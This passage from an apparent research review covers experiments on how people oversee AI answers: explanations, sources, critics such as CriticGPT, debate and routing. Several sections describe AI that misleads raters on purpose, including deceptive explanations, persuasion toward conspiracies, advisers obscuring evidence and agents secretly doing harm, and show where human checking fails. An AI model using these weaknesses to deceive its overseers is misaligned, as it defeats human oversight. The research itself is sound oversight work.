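People who had both the explanation and the passages still caught fewer of ChatGPT's errors than people who had only the passages. They evidently read the passages, since they took 2.7 minutes per claim.

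Each group judged ChatGPT's errors only about 70 times, so the figures in the right-hand column could each be off by more than ten points. The first group had no evidence and was mostly guessing, whereas Jain and colleagues' unaided raters could search the web. That may be why the passages raised accuracy by 14 points here, while raw search results barely helped in the Google DeepMind experiment.

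### Links that most people never open

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested explanations and sources separately, with 308 people and an analysis plan registered in advance. Each person answered eight hard factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. For each question they saw an answer from "Theta", a fictional AI whose responses the researchers prepared with ChatGPT and the search engine Perplexity. Theta was wrong on half the questions. The answer appeared alone, with a one-paragraph explanation, with three links to sources, or with both. People could open the links but not run their own searches.

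| What came with the AI's answer | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people agree with Theta more often, whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them agree more when it was right and less when it was wrong. As in the Google DeepMind experiment, showing people more gives higher average accuracy once the AI is right often enough, even though they catch fewer of its errors. Based on the table, the threshold for explanations is about 57%, which almost any assistant in real use would exceed.

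Everyone in this experiment saw an AI answer, so it has no unaided group and cannot measure overreliance in the strict sense. The researchers picked questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly, which partly explains the very low scores in the right-hand column.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link, and people opened at least one in only about a quarter of the cases where they could. When Theta was wrong, those who opened a link were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but opened none and 19.5% for those who had no links. Careful people are probably more likely to click, so reading the source may explain only part of the difference. Even with a relevant and mostly accurate source open, 63% of the answers were wrong. Some participants said that the mere presence of links made an answer more credible.

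Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. According to one, Brazil had more than two-thirds of its continent's people, but the populations given were 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People were right 30.3% of the time when a wrong explanation contradicted itself and 16.7% when it did not. The researchers did not assign the contradictions at random, so those three questions may just have been easier.

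### Evidence in the same window

Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, found no significant increase in overreliance from explanations. They gave 208 people recruited from Prolific eight claims each from professional fact-checking websites. A mid-sized open model supplied a verdict with its certainty as a percentage. Two evidence documents appeared below the verdict, and people could click to open them on the same page.

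One group got nothing more. A second group also read an explanation of the verdict that quoted or summarised the documents. For a claim that a windmill can never generate as much energy as went into building it, the explanation quoted a passage according to which a turbine on a good site could generate that much within three years. The third group read an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, which showed where the documents agreed or conflicted with the claim. Everyone then chose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research.

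| What people saw besides verdict, certainty and documents | Used a right verdict | Used a wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.8% | 35.5% |
| Explanation of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Explanation of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |

Warren and colleagues suggest that explanations tied to specific passages make it easier to see where the AI has gone wrong. One participant wrote, "Sometimes by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic."

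The result is weaker evidence for explanations than it may seem. All three groups had the documents, so the experiment tested whether adding an explanation does harm when people already have evidence. The second group used wrong verdicts four percentage points more often than the first, but with only 276 such decisions in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a true increase of ten points. In the same comparison, adding an explanation lowered people's accuracy on the AI's errors by 11 points in Si and colleagues' experiment and by 9 in Kim and colleagues'. The three results point in the same direction but differ in size, and chance could account for some of that difference.

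The question people answered may also matter. In a pilot, Warren and colleagues asked whether each claim was true or false, and people read the documents and largely ignored the AI. They then changed the question and added a five-minute limit so that people would pay more attention to the AI. "Do more research" is a safe choice for someone with doubts, but it isn't available to raters who have to give a verdict.

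The explanations did reduce how much people read. In the group without an explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had one. Some people evidently relied on the explanation instead of checking all the evidence.

### Showing only a probability

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, studied much simpler assistance. Participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true or false, and were given only the AI's probability that the statement was true and a link to a Google search. The AI was GPT-4o without web access, and the researchers adjusted its probabilities so that they were calibrated. Participants learned the right answer after each statement. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer and had a chance of winning $20 that rose with their accuracy.

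In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each, and the researchers measured how accurate they were at every level of AI confidence. The researchers used these results to predict which way of dividing the work would be best. In the second stage, they tested five preregistered arrangements on about 2,000 new people.

| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People without the AI's probability | 68.9% |
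| People who see the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without its probability | 74.7% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people who see its probability | 74.9% |

The best arrangement beat the AI alone by 1.6 points, the same gain Jain and colleagues got from routing. Nearly all of the gain came from dividing the work between people and the AI. Showing people the AI's probability on the statements they received added only 0.2 points, which could be chance (p = .44). This makes sense because the AI was unsure about those statements, and a probability near 50% gives a rater almost no information. The assistance added 3.5 points when people decided every statement. Quotations could still help with uncertain statements, but the experiment did not test them.

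These people followed the AI too little. Whenever the AI put the chance that a statement was true below about 33% or above 69%, they would have done better to accept its answer. In the log-odds sum from the theory section, they gave the AI's evidence about 0.8 times its proper weight and their own evidence about 1.6 times. Of the statements they rated as certainly false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting people's overconfidence in their own evidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting their underweighting of the AI would raise it by only 0.1. They did not preregister this part of the analysis, and it rests on stronger assumptions than the comparison of arrangements.

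Effort also fell modestly. People who saw the probability spent 44.6 seconds on a statement instead of 48.3, and their use of outside sources fell from 69% to 63% of statements. The drop was largest where the AI was confident. People spent about 40% less time when it gave a statement a 100% probability of being true than when it gave 50%. The lower effort hardly affected the quality of what they found out for themselves, except on statements that the AI rated as probably false, where they lost an estimated 2.7 points. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, every display made raters slower, probably because they had much more to read than one number.

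Agarwal and colleagues also estimated the results with a frontier model of mid-2026, GPT-5.6 Sol, with web access. It scored 86.4% alone. The best arrangement would still send people 13.9% of the statements, down from 45.5%, but would score only 86.7%. If people decided every statement after seeing the model's probability, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. The estimate assumes that people would react to a given probability from the new model as they did to the same probability from the old one. Errors in the labels also matter at this level of accuracy. The researchers checked 20 statements on which Sol disagreed with the label, and in 12 of them the label was wrong or ambiguous. Sol's true accuracy is therefore probably several points higher, and people's contribution is even harder to measure.

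### Wrong advice and "I don't know"

Raters can also decline to answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied that choice in five experiments with 3,132 people, using film trivia instead of fact-checking. Participants got six questions about small visual details, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always leave a question blank or say they didn't know. The researchers chose details that their AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong.

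In the first two experiments, 1a and 1b, people without AI declined to answer 36% and 44% of the questions. When people could ask the AI, they declined 6% and 3%. In the other three, experiments 2 to 4, half of the groups gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining. In experiment 4, people saw the AI's answer automatically instead of asking for it.

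| Experiment | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Right, no AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, unpaid | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2, paid for accuracy | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3, unpaid | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, paid for accuracy | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4, unpaid | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4, paid for accuracy | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People with AI gave fewer right answers in total, so some must have given up an answer that they knew or could have guessed. People with AI were also much more confident. In experiment 2, the average confidence of unpaid participants was 76 out of 100 with AI and 30 without it.

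When paid, people asked the AI for advice less often, on 4.5 questions instead of 5.3 in experiment 3, and were right more often. But they still gave about half as many right answers as paid people without AI, and their confidence hardly changed. Under the payment rule in experiment 3, the average person with AI would have lost about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with about 3 cents for the average person without it.

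Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people were not sensibly delegating to the AI, because it was unreliable. But participants had little way of knowing that. When the researchers put the same questions to three newer models, all three failed the hardest question but often answered the others correctly, so asking an AI about a film is not foolish in general. Nobody has yet tested whether an AI that is usually right reduces "I don't know" answers by as much.

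If the effect carries over to rating, a company could miss items that need a specialist. Jain and colleagues' raters could choose "can't confidently assess", and a company could send those items to a specialist. A rater shown a wrong verdict might choose "accurate" instead.

### Why people follow a wrong explanation

Part of the reason is that checking takes time. Si and colleagues' participants needed two and a half times as long to read the passages as to read an explanation. The setting also matters. The 16 people whom Kim and colleagues first watched using ChatGPT over video calls checked sources in 64% of cases, compared with 26% in the online experiment, where nobody was watching. Warren and colleagues showed the documents in the same window, and all but three of their 208 participants opened at least one. Easy access seems to do more than money, since most of the effect in the trivia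 experiments remained when participants were paid, and Jain and colleagues' bonus did not reduce overreliance.

Anchoring, the tendency to start from the first answer one sees and adjust it too little, may also contribute. It would explain why people with a fair guess about a film gave the AI's answer instead. However, Agarwal and colleagues' participants saw the AI's probability first and then moved too far away from it. A bare number may be a weaker anchor than a complete answer. None of these researchers tested anchoring directly by comparing people who committed to an answer before seeing the AI's with people who saw the AI's first.

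The evidence for fluency is stronger. Language models write smoothly whether or not they are right, and people who know little about a topic judge an explanation largely by how it reads. Kim and colleagues' participants rated how well Theta justified its answers on a scale from 1 to 7, and the average was 5.52 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones. In the video calls, many people also took ChatGPT's explanation as an account of how it had reached its answer. Sun (2026) warns in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that an explanation can be readable and persuasive without matching how the model decided.

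Fluency also helps explain how people avoid being misled by wrong explanations. Si and colleagues read the reasons people gave for judging correctly despite a wrong explanation, and in 41% of cases people had noticed that the explanation contradicted itself. One claim said, in deliberately odd wording, that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. ChatGPT called this false, then gave his place of death in Massachusetts and his cemetery in New York. A better model would probably contradict itself less often, so raters would have fewer clues when it was wrong.

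### Evidence chosen to mislead

Reading the evidence protects raters only if the evidence is fair, and in these experiments it mostly was. In Si and colleagues' experiment, a search program picked the passages before ChatGPT gave a verdict. Kim and colleagues checked that their links were real and relevant, and found that the pages were mostly accurate. Warren and colleagues told participants to treat every document as reasonably reliable and left out the publishers' names. Some participants then took statistics as a sign that a source was respectable, which a dishonest assistant could exploit.

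For 18.5% of the claims in Si and colleagues' data, the ten passages happened to lack at least part of the evidence a reader needed. ChatGPT was right on 68% of those claims, compared with 80% of the others. People given the passages also did worse on the claims with missing evidence, sometimes much worse.

Kim and colleagues came closer to testing a one-sided assistant. To produce Theta's wrong answers, they asked ChatGPT why the wrong answer was correct, and they sent Perplexity the same request to get the links. The search started from a false premise, but the pages it returned still let a careful reader find the truth. This is reassuring about an assistant that is mistaken, but not about one that means to deceive, which would have avoided those pages. Warren and colleagues warn that quotations taken out of context could be "highly persuasive". Their participants often noticed when an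 explanation did not fit the documents, but each claim had only two documents, and the researchers doubt that people would do as well with longer or more complex ones.

Researchers have tested AI that misleads on purpose, mostly with arguments. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), 1,192 people rated their belief in true and false news headlines before and after reading GPT-3's verdict. The researchers generated deceptive explanations by having GPT-3 finish a sentence such as "This is false because..." about a true headline. Deceptive systems that gave explanations were more convincing than honest ones and could strengthen belief in misinformation.

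In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans talked with a newer model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The model argued either for or against the theory. It changed average belief substantially in both directions, and arguing for the truth had no consistent advantage. Later corrections reversed the increase in belief. People trusted AI more after it argued for the conspiracy than after it argued against it.

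A direct test for oversight would combine the two kinds of experiment. The assistant would have to use genuine quotations, as Jain and colleagues' program requires, but the researchers would instruct or train it to lead raters to the wrong verdict. They could then compare raters who saw only its quotations with raters who worked alone, and measure whether raters could correct the resulting errors by searching the web themselves.

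## Experiments with critiques and opposing arguments

Quotations help a rater who knows what to check, but with some errors the rater doesn't know where to look. Suppose a user asks for a Python function that opens files only if they are in the folder "/safedir". ChatGPT's function checks whether the file's path starts with "/safedir". The code looks right, but it would also open a file in the folder "/safedir-old". A rater might never think of that, but could confirm it in seconds once someone pointed it out.

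A critique gives the rater a list of alleged flaws rather than a verdict. Each flaw is attached to a passage of the answer, so the rater can accept or reject them one by one. OpenAI had already seen a similar benefit with book summaries, which people found much easier to judge when they also had summaries of the chapters. But a critic trained to find flaws will also report some that don't exist, and the rater sees no defense of the answer.

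In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two AIs argue for rival answers, so each answer has a defender. The rater, called the judge, doesn't have to find the flaw in an answer, because the opposing debater wins by exposing it.

### CriticGPT

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a version of GPT-4 to criticise ChatGPT's code. They paid contractors to hide subtle bugs in that code and to describe each bug as if they had caught it in a review. The contractors were also meant to check that an existing AI critic missed the bug at least one time in three. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code, which was easy because they knew what the critiques should have found. The researchers used these rankings to train the critic, called CriticGPT, much as OpenAI trained ChatGPT.

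The researchers tested CriticGPT on hidden bugs and on real ChatGPT errors that an earlier rater had caught. Contractors with a median of five years' Python experience wrote critiques. They could run the code and spent about 50 minutes on each critique. Some worked alone, while others started from CriticGPT's critique, which they could cut, edit or extend. Other contractors rated the critiques without knowing who or what had written them.

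| Who wrote the critique | Real problems found | Invented bugs and trivial complaints |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | fewest | fewest |
| CriticGPT alone | substantially more | most |
| People starting from CriticGPT's critique | about as many as CriticGPT | in between |

McAleese and colleagues attribute the human reviewers' low score mainly to their shorter reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge of particular software libraries, and last to the difficulty of some bugs.

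People therefore did not increase the number of problems found, but they deleted some of the invented ones, which produced a kind of complementarity. At the same rate of invented problems, people working with CriticGPT wrote more complete critiques than the model wrote alone at any of its settings. However, raters did not value the joint critiques more than CriticGPT's own. They preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those of unaided people in 62.8% of comparisons, and the joint critiques to those of unaided people in 60.4%.

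Longer critiques catch more bugs but also invent more bugs that aren't there. CriticGPT produced 28 candidate critiques for each piece of code, and a program chose the one with the highest quality score plus a bonus for every passage the critique flagged. Raising the bonus gave longer critiques. McAleese and colleagues do not know which bonus size is best for training a model, since finding out would mean collecting a separate set of ratings for each one and training on it.

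These tests also leave it unclear whether critiques make raters' verdicts more accurate. All the test code contained a known bug, so the experiment could not measure how often a critique leads a rater to fault correct code. A third test came closer, using ChatGPT answers that a first rater had called "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem in one of these answers, a second rater saw the answer and the critique. Second raters marked down 24% of these answers substantially, compared with 6% when they had no critique. Some of that difference must reflect real errors, but the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, and there were no golden labels to show how many second raters had been misled. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) acknowledges that trainers sometimes make labelling mistakes after seeing an invented bug.

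In the one experiment that scored verdicts, contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a hard programming problem was correct, without running either. An early critic did not help them significantly. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the comparison was uneven, because they had to sample ChatGPT many times to get a correct solution to such problems but asked for only one critique of each solution.

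### Critics since 2024

OpenAI's next reviewer was built for programmers instead of raters. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, deliberately let it miss some bugs so that it would raise fewer false alarms, because people stop using a noisy tool. They weigh each comment like this:

*value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm*

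If a missed bug takes an hour to repair, checking a comment takes five minutes, and a false alarm wastes another five, a critic's comment is worth making when it has more than about a 15% chance of being right. That threshold rises to 54% if the reader can't check the comment properly and a false alarm does as much harm as a missed bug, as it might when a rater marks a good answer wrong. A critic tuned for professional programmers may therefore be badly tuned for raters, and vice versa.

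When this reviewer comments on a proposed change at OpenAI, the programmer alters the code in 52.7% of cases. This shows that people take the comments seriously, but not that the comments are right. Trębacz and colleagues also call overreliance a serious risk, because teams may come to treat a review without comments as a guarantee of safety.

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to frontier models and two commercial review tools. The best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30. Together they found 93, because some errors missed by one system were caught by another. The seven that no system found were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. Critiques address what an answer contains, so a rater who relies on them is poorly protected against an answer that misleads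 by leaving something out.

Litvak did not count false alarms, but *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured how often AI criticism is correct. Scientists judged the individual criticisms in human and AI reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. The best-rated human reviewer's criticisms were correct 92.3% of the time. Those of the three AI reviewers were correct 6 to 10 percentage points less often, so roughly one in six was wrong, although the AI reviewers raised more significant issues. Both studies tested the critics and not raters who use them, so CriticGPT's negative result on competition code still has no modern counterpart.

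### Debates about a story

The early tests of debate with human judges found no benefit. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave judges questions about stories too long to read in full in the time allowed. People who knew the story wrote an argument for the right answer and another for a wrong one, with quotations. The quotations raised the judges' accuracy, but the arguments did not.

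In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), the same group tested whether arguments help judges more when each side can reply to the other. They hired professional writers to add counter-arguments and kept the best 16 of 32 judges. Every judge saw the quotations and had up to five minutes per judgment with the text at hand. The judges chose the right answer 74.8% of the time without arguments and 72.2% of the time with arguments and counter-arguments, a difference that could be due to chance.

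One question shows why arguments can fail. It asks what an alien ship that has captured some people is mainly concerned with. The right answer is delivering them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one is delivering them unharmed to bounty hunters. Both writers quoted the same line, in which the ship begs a passenger not to get hurt. The dishonest writer reasoned that bounty hunters typically want their captives undamaged. The honest writer replied that the story never mentions bounty hunters. That settles the question, but a judge can confirm it only by reading the whole story.

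Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) got better results in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, using a longer exchange and judges who could not see the story. Most of the debaters came from New York University's debate team. They could reveal short quotations from the story, which the software marked as genuine, and the judge could ask questions and decided when to end the debate. For comparison, other judges questioned a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of sessions with one adviser, and the debates were about a third shorter.

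The errors had different causes too. In 46% of the debates that led to a wrong judgment, the honest debater had missed an important argument or quotation. In 52% of the single-adviser sessions that did, the adviser had obscured the evidence. Michael and colleagues conclude that debate should improve relative to a single adviser as AI improves, because more skilled debaters would miss less and more skilled advisers would be better at obscuring evidence. But when they replaced the human debaters with GPT-4, debate did no better than a single adviser.

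Khan and colleagues (2024) later did find gains with AI debaters on the same kind of question, again with the text hidden from the judge. According to Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and making the debaters more persuasive helped further. With a single adviser, however, judges agreed more often with a stronger adviser and were less accurate. Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested debate on many more tasks, but with AI models as judges. When no information was hidden from the judge, debate did not consistently beat having the judge answer alone.

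The positive and null results come from different comparisons. Parrish and colleagues compared arguments plus quotations with quotations alone. Michael and colleagues had no group that saw only the quotations, and their judges would have been guessing without the debaters. Their result is good evidence that judges learn more hidden information from two opposed experts than from one unreliable expert, but it doesn't show that the arguing adds anything to the evidence revealed during the debate. Jain and colleagues, whose raters could search the web, found no benefit from a pair of opposed fact-checks, which fits the null results.

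### Debates about facts

In the two newest experiments with people, the judges lack expertise, but no information is hidden from them. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half of whom were sceptical of the scientific consensus on COVID-19. They judged claims about the disease before and after three rounds with either two GPT-4o debaters or a single GPT-4o adviser, which again argued for the wrong answer about half the time. The AI cited sources and answered the judges' questions.

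Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy with the single adviser barely changed, from 61.4% to 60.0%. That small change combines two large effects, which can be separated using the paper's breakdown by who argued for what.

| | Judge right before | Judge right after |
|---|---|---|
| Single adviser, arguing for the right answer | 62% | 84% |
| Single adviser, arguing for the wrong answer | 61% | 37% |
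| Two debaters | 63% | 70% |

The second row shows direct overreliance, since the same people were right more often before they heard from the AI. Debate avoided most of this. Judges with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of sessions with an adviser.

But a real assistant isn't wrong half the time. If judges kept behaving as they do in the table, a single adviser would give higher average accuracy than debate once it was right more than about 70% of the time, as fact-checking assistants already are. Si and colleagues had found the same trade-off with paired explanations. Debate is therefore easiest to defend where a company cares more about the errors judges miss than about average accuracy, or where it suspects the AI is choosing which side to argue.

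Carro and colleagues used a much newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, and little-known topics in science and technology, such as whether supersonic airliners ever flew commercially. The judges began with roughly equal numbers of true and false beliefs about the general topic. Their accuracy on a specific question rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read one debate, and went from 51.3% to 48.8% with a single adviser.

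The improvement is statistically significant, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing, and the result comes from only about 90 judges. Accuracy rises to 61.3% when judges who read a debate before discussing it in a group are included. Judges who said they were at least 85% sure afterwards were right 75% of the time, but they made up little more than a quarter of the total. A confidence-weighted vote among several judges after the debate raised accuracy to 65.3%, and discussion among them did not improve it further.

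The paper's title contrasts people, who learned from debate, with weaker AI models, which mostly did not. This contrast makes the people look like better judges than they were. GPT-5.2, one of the models acting as judge, was right 84.9% of the time before it read any debate and 90.4% afterwards. Claude Sonnet 4 started at about the same level and fell to 78.9%, a drop that may be due to chance. Human judges started out far less accurate and, although they improved, were still much less accurate than either model after the debates.

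### Answering when sure and deferring otherwise

If a person and an AI together beat both alone, that does not necessarily mean the person caught the AI's mistakes. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman and colleagues reported that people who could talk to a language model answered hard multiple-choice questions more accurately than unaided people or the model alone. They credited tactics such as cross-examining the model.

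Recchia and colleagues reexamined the transcripts and found that, on questions testing factual knowledge, people sent an average of 4.5 messages when they were right and 5.6 when they were wrong. They did best when they sent none. A second dataset with a stronger model showed the same pattern. This suggests that people used a simpler strategy, answering the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise accepting the model's. The evidence is indirect, because people probably talk for longer about harder questions. The strategy also doesn't explain the gains on Bowman and colleagues' other task, questions about long stories, where people had no prior knowledge to use. Recchia and colleagues therefore say only that the strategy "likely contributed" to the gains.

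Copying a model's answers when unsure can produce complementarity without any checking. Suppose a test has 100 questions with four options each. A person feels sure about 30 of them and is right on 27, and the model is right on 60% of every kind of question. The person answers the 30 and copies the model on the other 70, of which it gets 42 right. The total is 69, compared with 60 for the model alone and about 45 for the person alone, who would have to guess on the 70. But the person also accepts all 28 of the model's errors on the questions where they needed help.

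If the model is instead right 95% of the time, the same strategy gives 27 + 66.5, or 93.5%, which is 1.5 points worse than the model alone. The earlier gain came entirely from facts that the person knew and the model did not, and there are fewer such facts with every new model. Without them, the person can only defer to the model. A person who defers on every unfamiliar question catches none of the model's errors on those questions, whether accidental or deliberate, and amplified oversight is meant for those questions.

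More demanding methods also weaken as the skill gap between overseer and AI grows, though less abruptly. Engels and colleagues (2025) compared four kinds of contest between a weaker overseer and a stronger AI. According to the summary in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), debate had the highest success rate for a given gap, but the success rates of all four fell as the AI became stronger.

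### Seeing both arguments before asking

Recchia and colleagues then tried to create conditions in which the strategy would not work. They recruited 192 people on Prolific and gave them questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two answers, and participants working alone did barely better than chance. They could then talk freely to GPT-3.5, which was right on 75% of the questions when asked directly. Half of the participants first read an argument by the model for each answer.

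People who had not read the arguments scored 69%, significantly worse than the model they were consulting. Those who had read them scored 73%, no better than the model. But Recchia and colleagues report that the arguments made people more accurate on the questions the model got wrong, with no sign of a loss on the others. If accuracy on the others stayed the same, the overall four-point difference would mean a gain of about 16 points on the quarter of questions the model got wrong.

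This is the result one would hope for from an oversight method, but it needs to be replicated. The researchers did not plan this comparison in advance, and the planned comparisons of overall accuracy showed no benefit. The researchers also read the 72 conversations in which someone reached the right answer even though the model's direct answer was wrong. In 20 of them, the model switched to the right answer and argued for it. In another 40, people caught the model contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both.

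The model's own score of 75% is a hard baseline to beat here because the adviser argued for the answer it favoured. Recchia and colleagues call this "open consultancy", and they knew of no public test in which an oversight method had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a frontier model. The debate experiments of Michael, Rahman and Carro all used an adviser who was wrong half the time, so a judge who always trusted the adviser would score 50%.

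### Research that made people surer of wrong answers

For their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 British freelancers, paid them $17.50 per question and gave each of them 48 questions from the same four fields over several weeks. For each question, people estimated how likely each answer was to be correct, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and revised their estimates. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave final estimates. They knew that the AI was right most of the time but not always. Half of them also got six questions, written by GPT-4, that they could research to test its answer.

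People with the suggested questions were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for people without them and 75% for GPT-4 alone. In the first of two waves of recruits, the suggestions made people slightly but significantly less accurate. Legal, medical and language experts later reviewed the suggestions for the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, and judged only 39% of the suggestions likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. The experts found at least one good suggestion for every question, but people had to pick it out from the rest.

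Researching the AI's answer made people more confident in it, even when it was wrong, although their confidence rose less in that case. In their written reasons, people often said they had looked for something that contradicted the AI, found nothing, and taken that as confirmation. One person wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct."

Finding no contradiction is some evidence that the AI's answer is right, so a rise in confidence can be reasonable in a single case. Suppose that 20 minutes of research turns up a contradiction for 40% of the AI's wrong answers and, through misreading, for 5% of its right ones. Someone who starts out 75% confident should rise to about 83% after finding nothing and drop to about 27% after finding a contradiction. If people know the two rates, whatever they are, their confidence in wrong answers should fall on average when measured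 in log-odds, as Recchia and colleagues measured it. In the experiment it rose, so people must have read too much into finding nothing or counted as support some things that were not.

Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, favouring information that fits what one already believes. They limit the conclusion to simple methods and to people judging outside their own field, and they did not test a debate with several rounds. Debate experiments usually hide which side the AI favours, but they worry that raters in real use will often know the AI's answer or be able to guess it. Someone judging whether a capable model is telling the truth about its own aims may already be inclined to believe it, because it has been right about nearly everything else.

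## Test suites of 2026: many tasks instead of one

Jain and colleagues tested routing and assistance on a single task, checking sentences one at a time. On that task, people happened to beat the AI on the sentences it was unsure about. Jain then directed two larger studies to test whether the gain carries over to other tasks. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, by Xu and colleagues, appeared in May 2026. A study by Shi and colleagues, led by Sampura Research with a co-author from the UK AI Security Institute, followed in October and used tasks closer to overseeing AI.

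### Routing across nine sources

Xu and colleagues took 1,886 questions from nine existing datasets and had GPT-5-mini, a smaller version of OpenAI's GPT-5, answer each one 20 times. They treated its most common answer as the AI's answer. About 420 people from Prolific answered the same questions, with at least three per question. These participants could search the web and consult other AI tools, as long as they didn't rely on AI alone, so they were "unaided" only in a looser sense than usual.

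The researchers excluded one dataset of short factual questions because the AI got 98.3% of them right. They used 40% of the remaining questions to choose the routing thresholds and scored every method on the other 952. Jain and colleagues had no separate test set. The human scores in the table are based on majority votes of three people.

| Task | What the question asks | People | AI | Oracle router |
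|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Search | Look up facts and combine them | 69.4% | 86.7% | 92.8% |
| QuALITY | Answer a question about a long story | 61.1% | 80.6% | 89.4% |
| BIG-Bench | Solve puzzles, interpret humour and so on | 29.7% | 61.6% | 68.5% |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 44.3% | 68.2% | 78.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Answer expert academic questions | 12.5% | 19.3% | 25.0% |
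| Hidden Agenda | Is an AI tutor secretly steering the user? | 83.3% | 81.7% | 93.3% |
| SHADE-Arena | Is an AI agent secretly doing harm? | 42.2% | 57.8% | 79.7% |
| Web of Lies | Is an assistant promoting a falsehood? | 73.3% | 81.7% | 93.3% |
| All | | 49.9% | 68.9% | 77.8% |

The AI beat people on every task except Hidden Agenda. People were right and the AI wrong on 85 questions (8.9%), which is the most a router could gain by sending questions to people. The best router scored 69.3%, getting four more questions right than the AI alone. It sent people only nine of the 85, so it must have replaced about five of the AI's right answers with wrong ones. Three of the four extra right answers came from FACTS Search, the task most like fact-checking.

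This router used the AI's stated confidence, which the researchers rescaled to match its accuracy. Xu and colleagues compared the AI's average confidence across four groups of questions. It was 0.81 where both people and the AI were right, 0.77 where only the AI was right, 0.65 where only people were right, and 0.52 where both were wrong. The AI was least confident on questions that people also got wrong, so sending those to people would not have helped. The questions that only people got right lay in the middle of the range, mixed with many that the AI had answered correctly. Even with a threshold chosen in hindsight on the test questions, the router would have scored only 69.5%.

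The study was too small to show whether the 0.4-point gain is real. The researchers had planned for an effect as large as Jain and colleagues', which required 1,500 questions, but they had 952 left after setting some aside to choose thresholds. They estimated a 5.4% chance of detecting a true gain of 0.4 points, compared with the 5% chance of a positive result if routing had no effect.

### Two candidate answers, or a list of subtasks

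Xu and colleagues also tried two kinds of assistance on the questions the model was least confident about, 122 of them in the test set. One shows the rater the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. The other splits the question into subtasks, about nine on average. The model answers each subtask and states its confidence, and the rater must answer those where its confidence is below 0.8, about a fifth of them. The model then combines all the answers into a final one, so the rater never judges the whole question.

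| Average individual | AI right (46) | AI wrong (76) | All 122 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 43.5% | 19.3% | 28.4% |
| Two candidate answers | 60.9% | 24.6% | 38.3% |
| Subtasks | 35.8% | 20.5% | 26.3% |

The candidate answers raised people's accuracy by ten points, to just above the AI's 37.7%. Most of the gain came on questions the AI got right (17.4 points, p = .006). The 5.3-point gain on questions it got wrong could be chance (p = .213). The overall gain was smaller under majority voting, where three unaided people scored 35.2% and three assisted people scored 38.5%, one question more than the AI.

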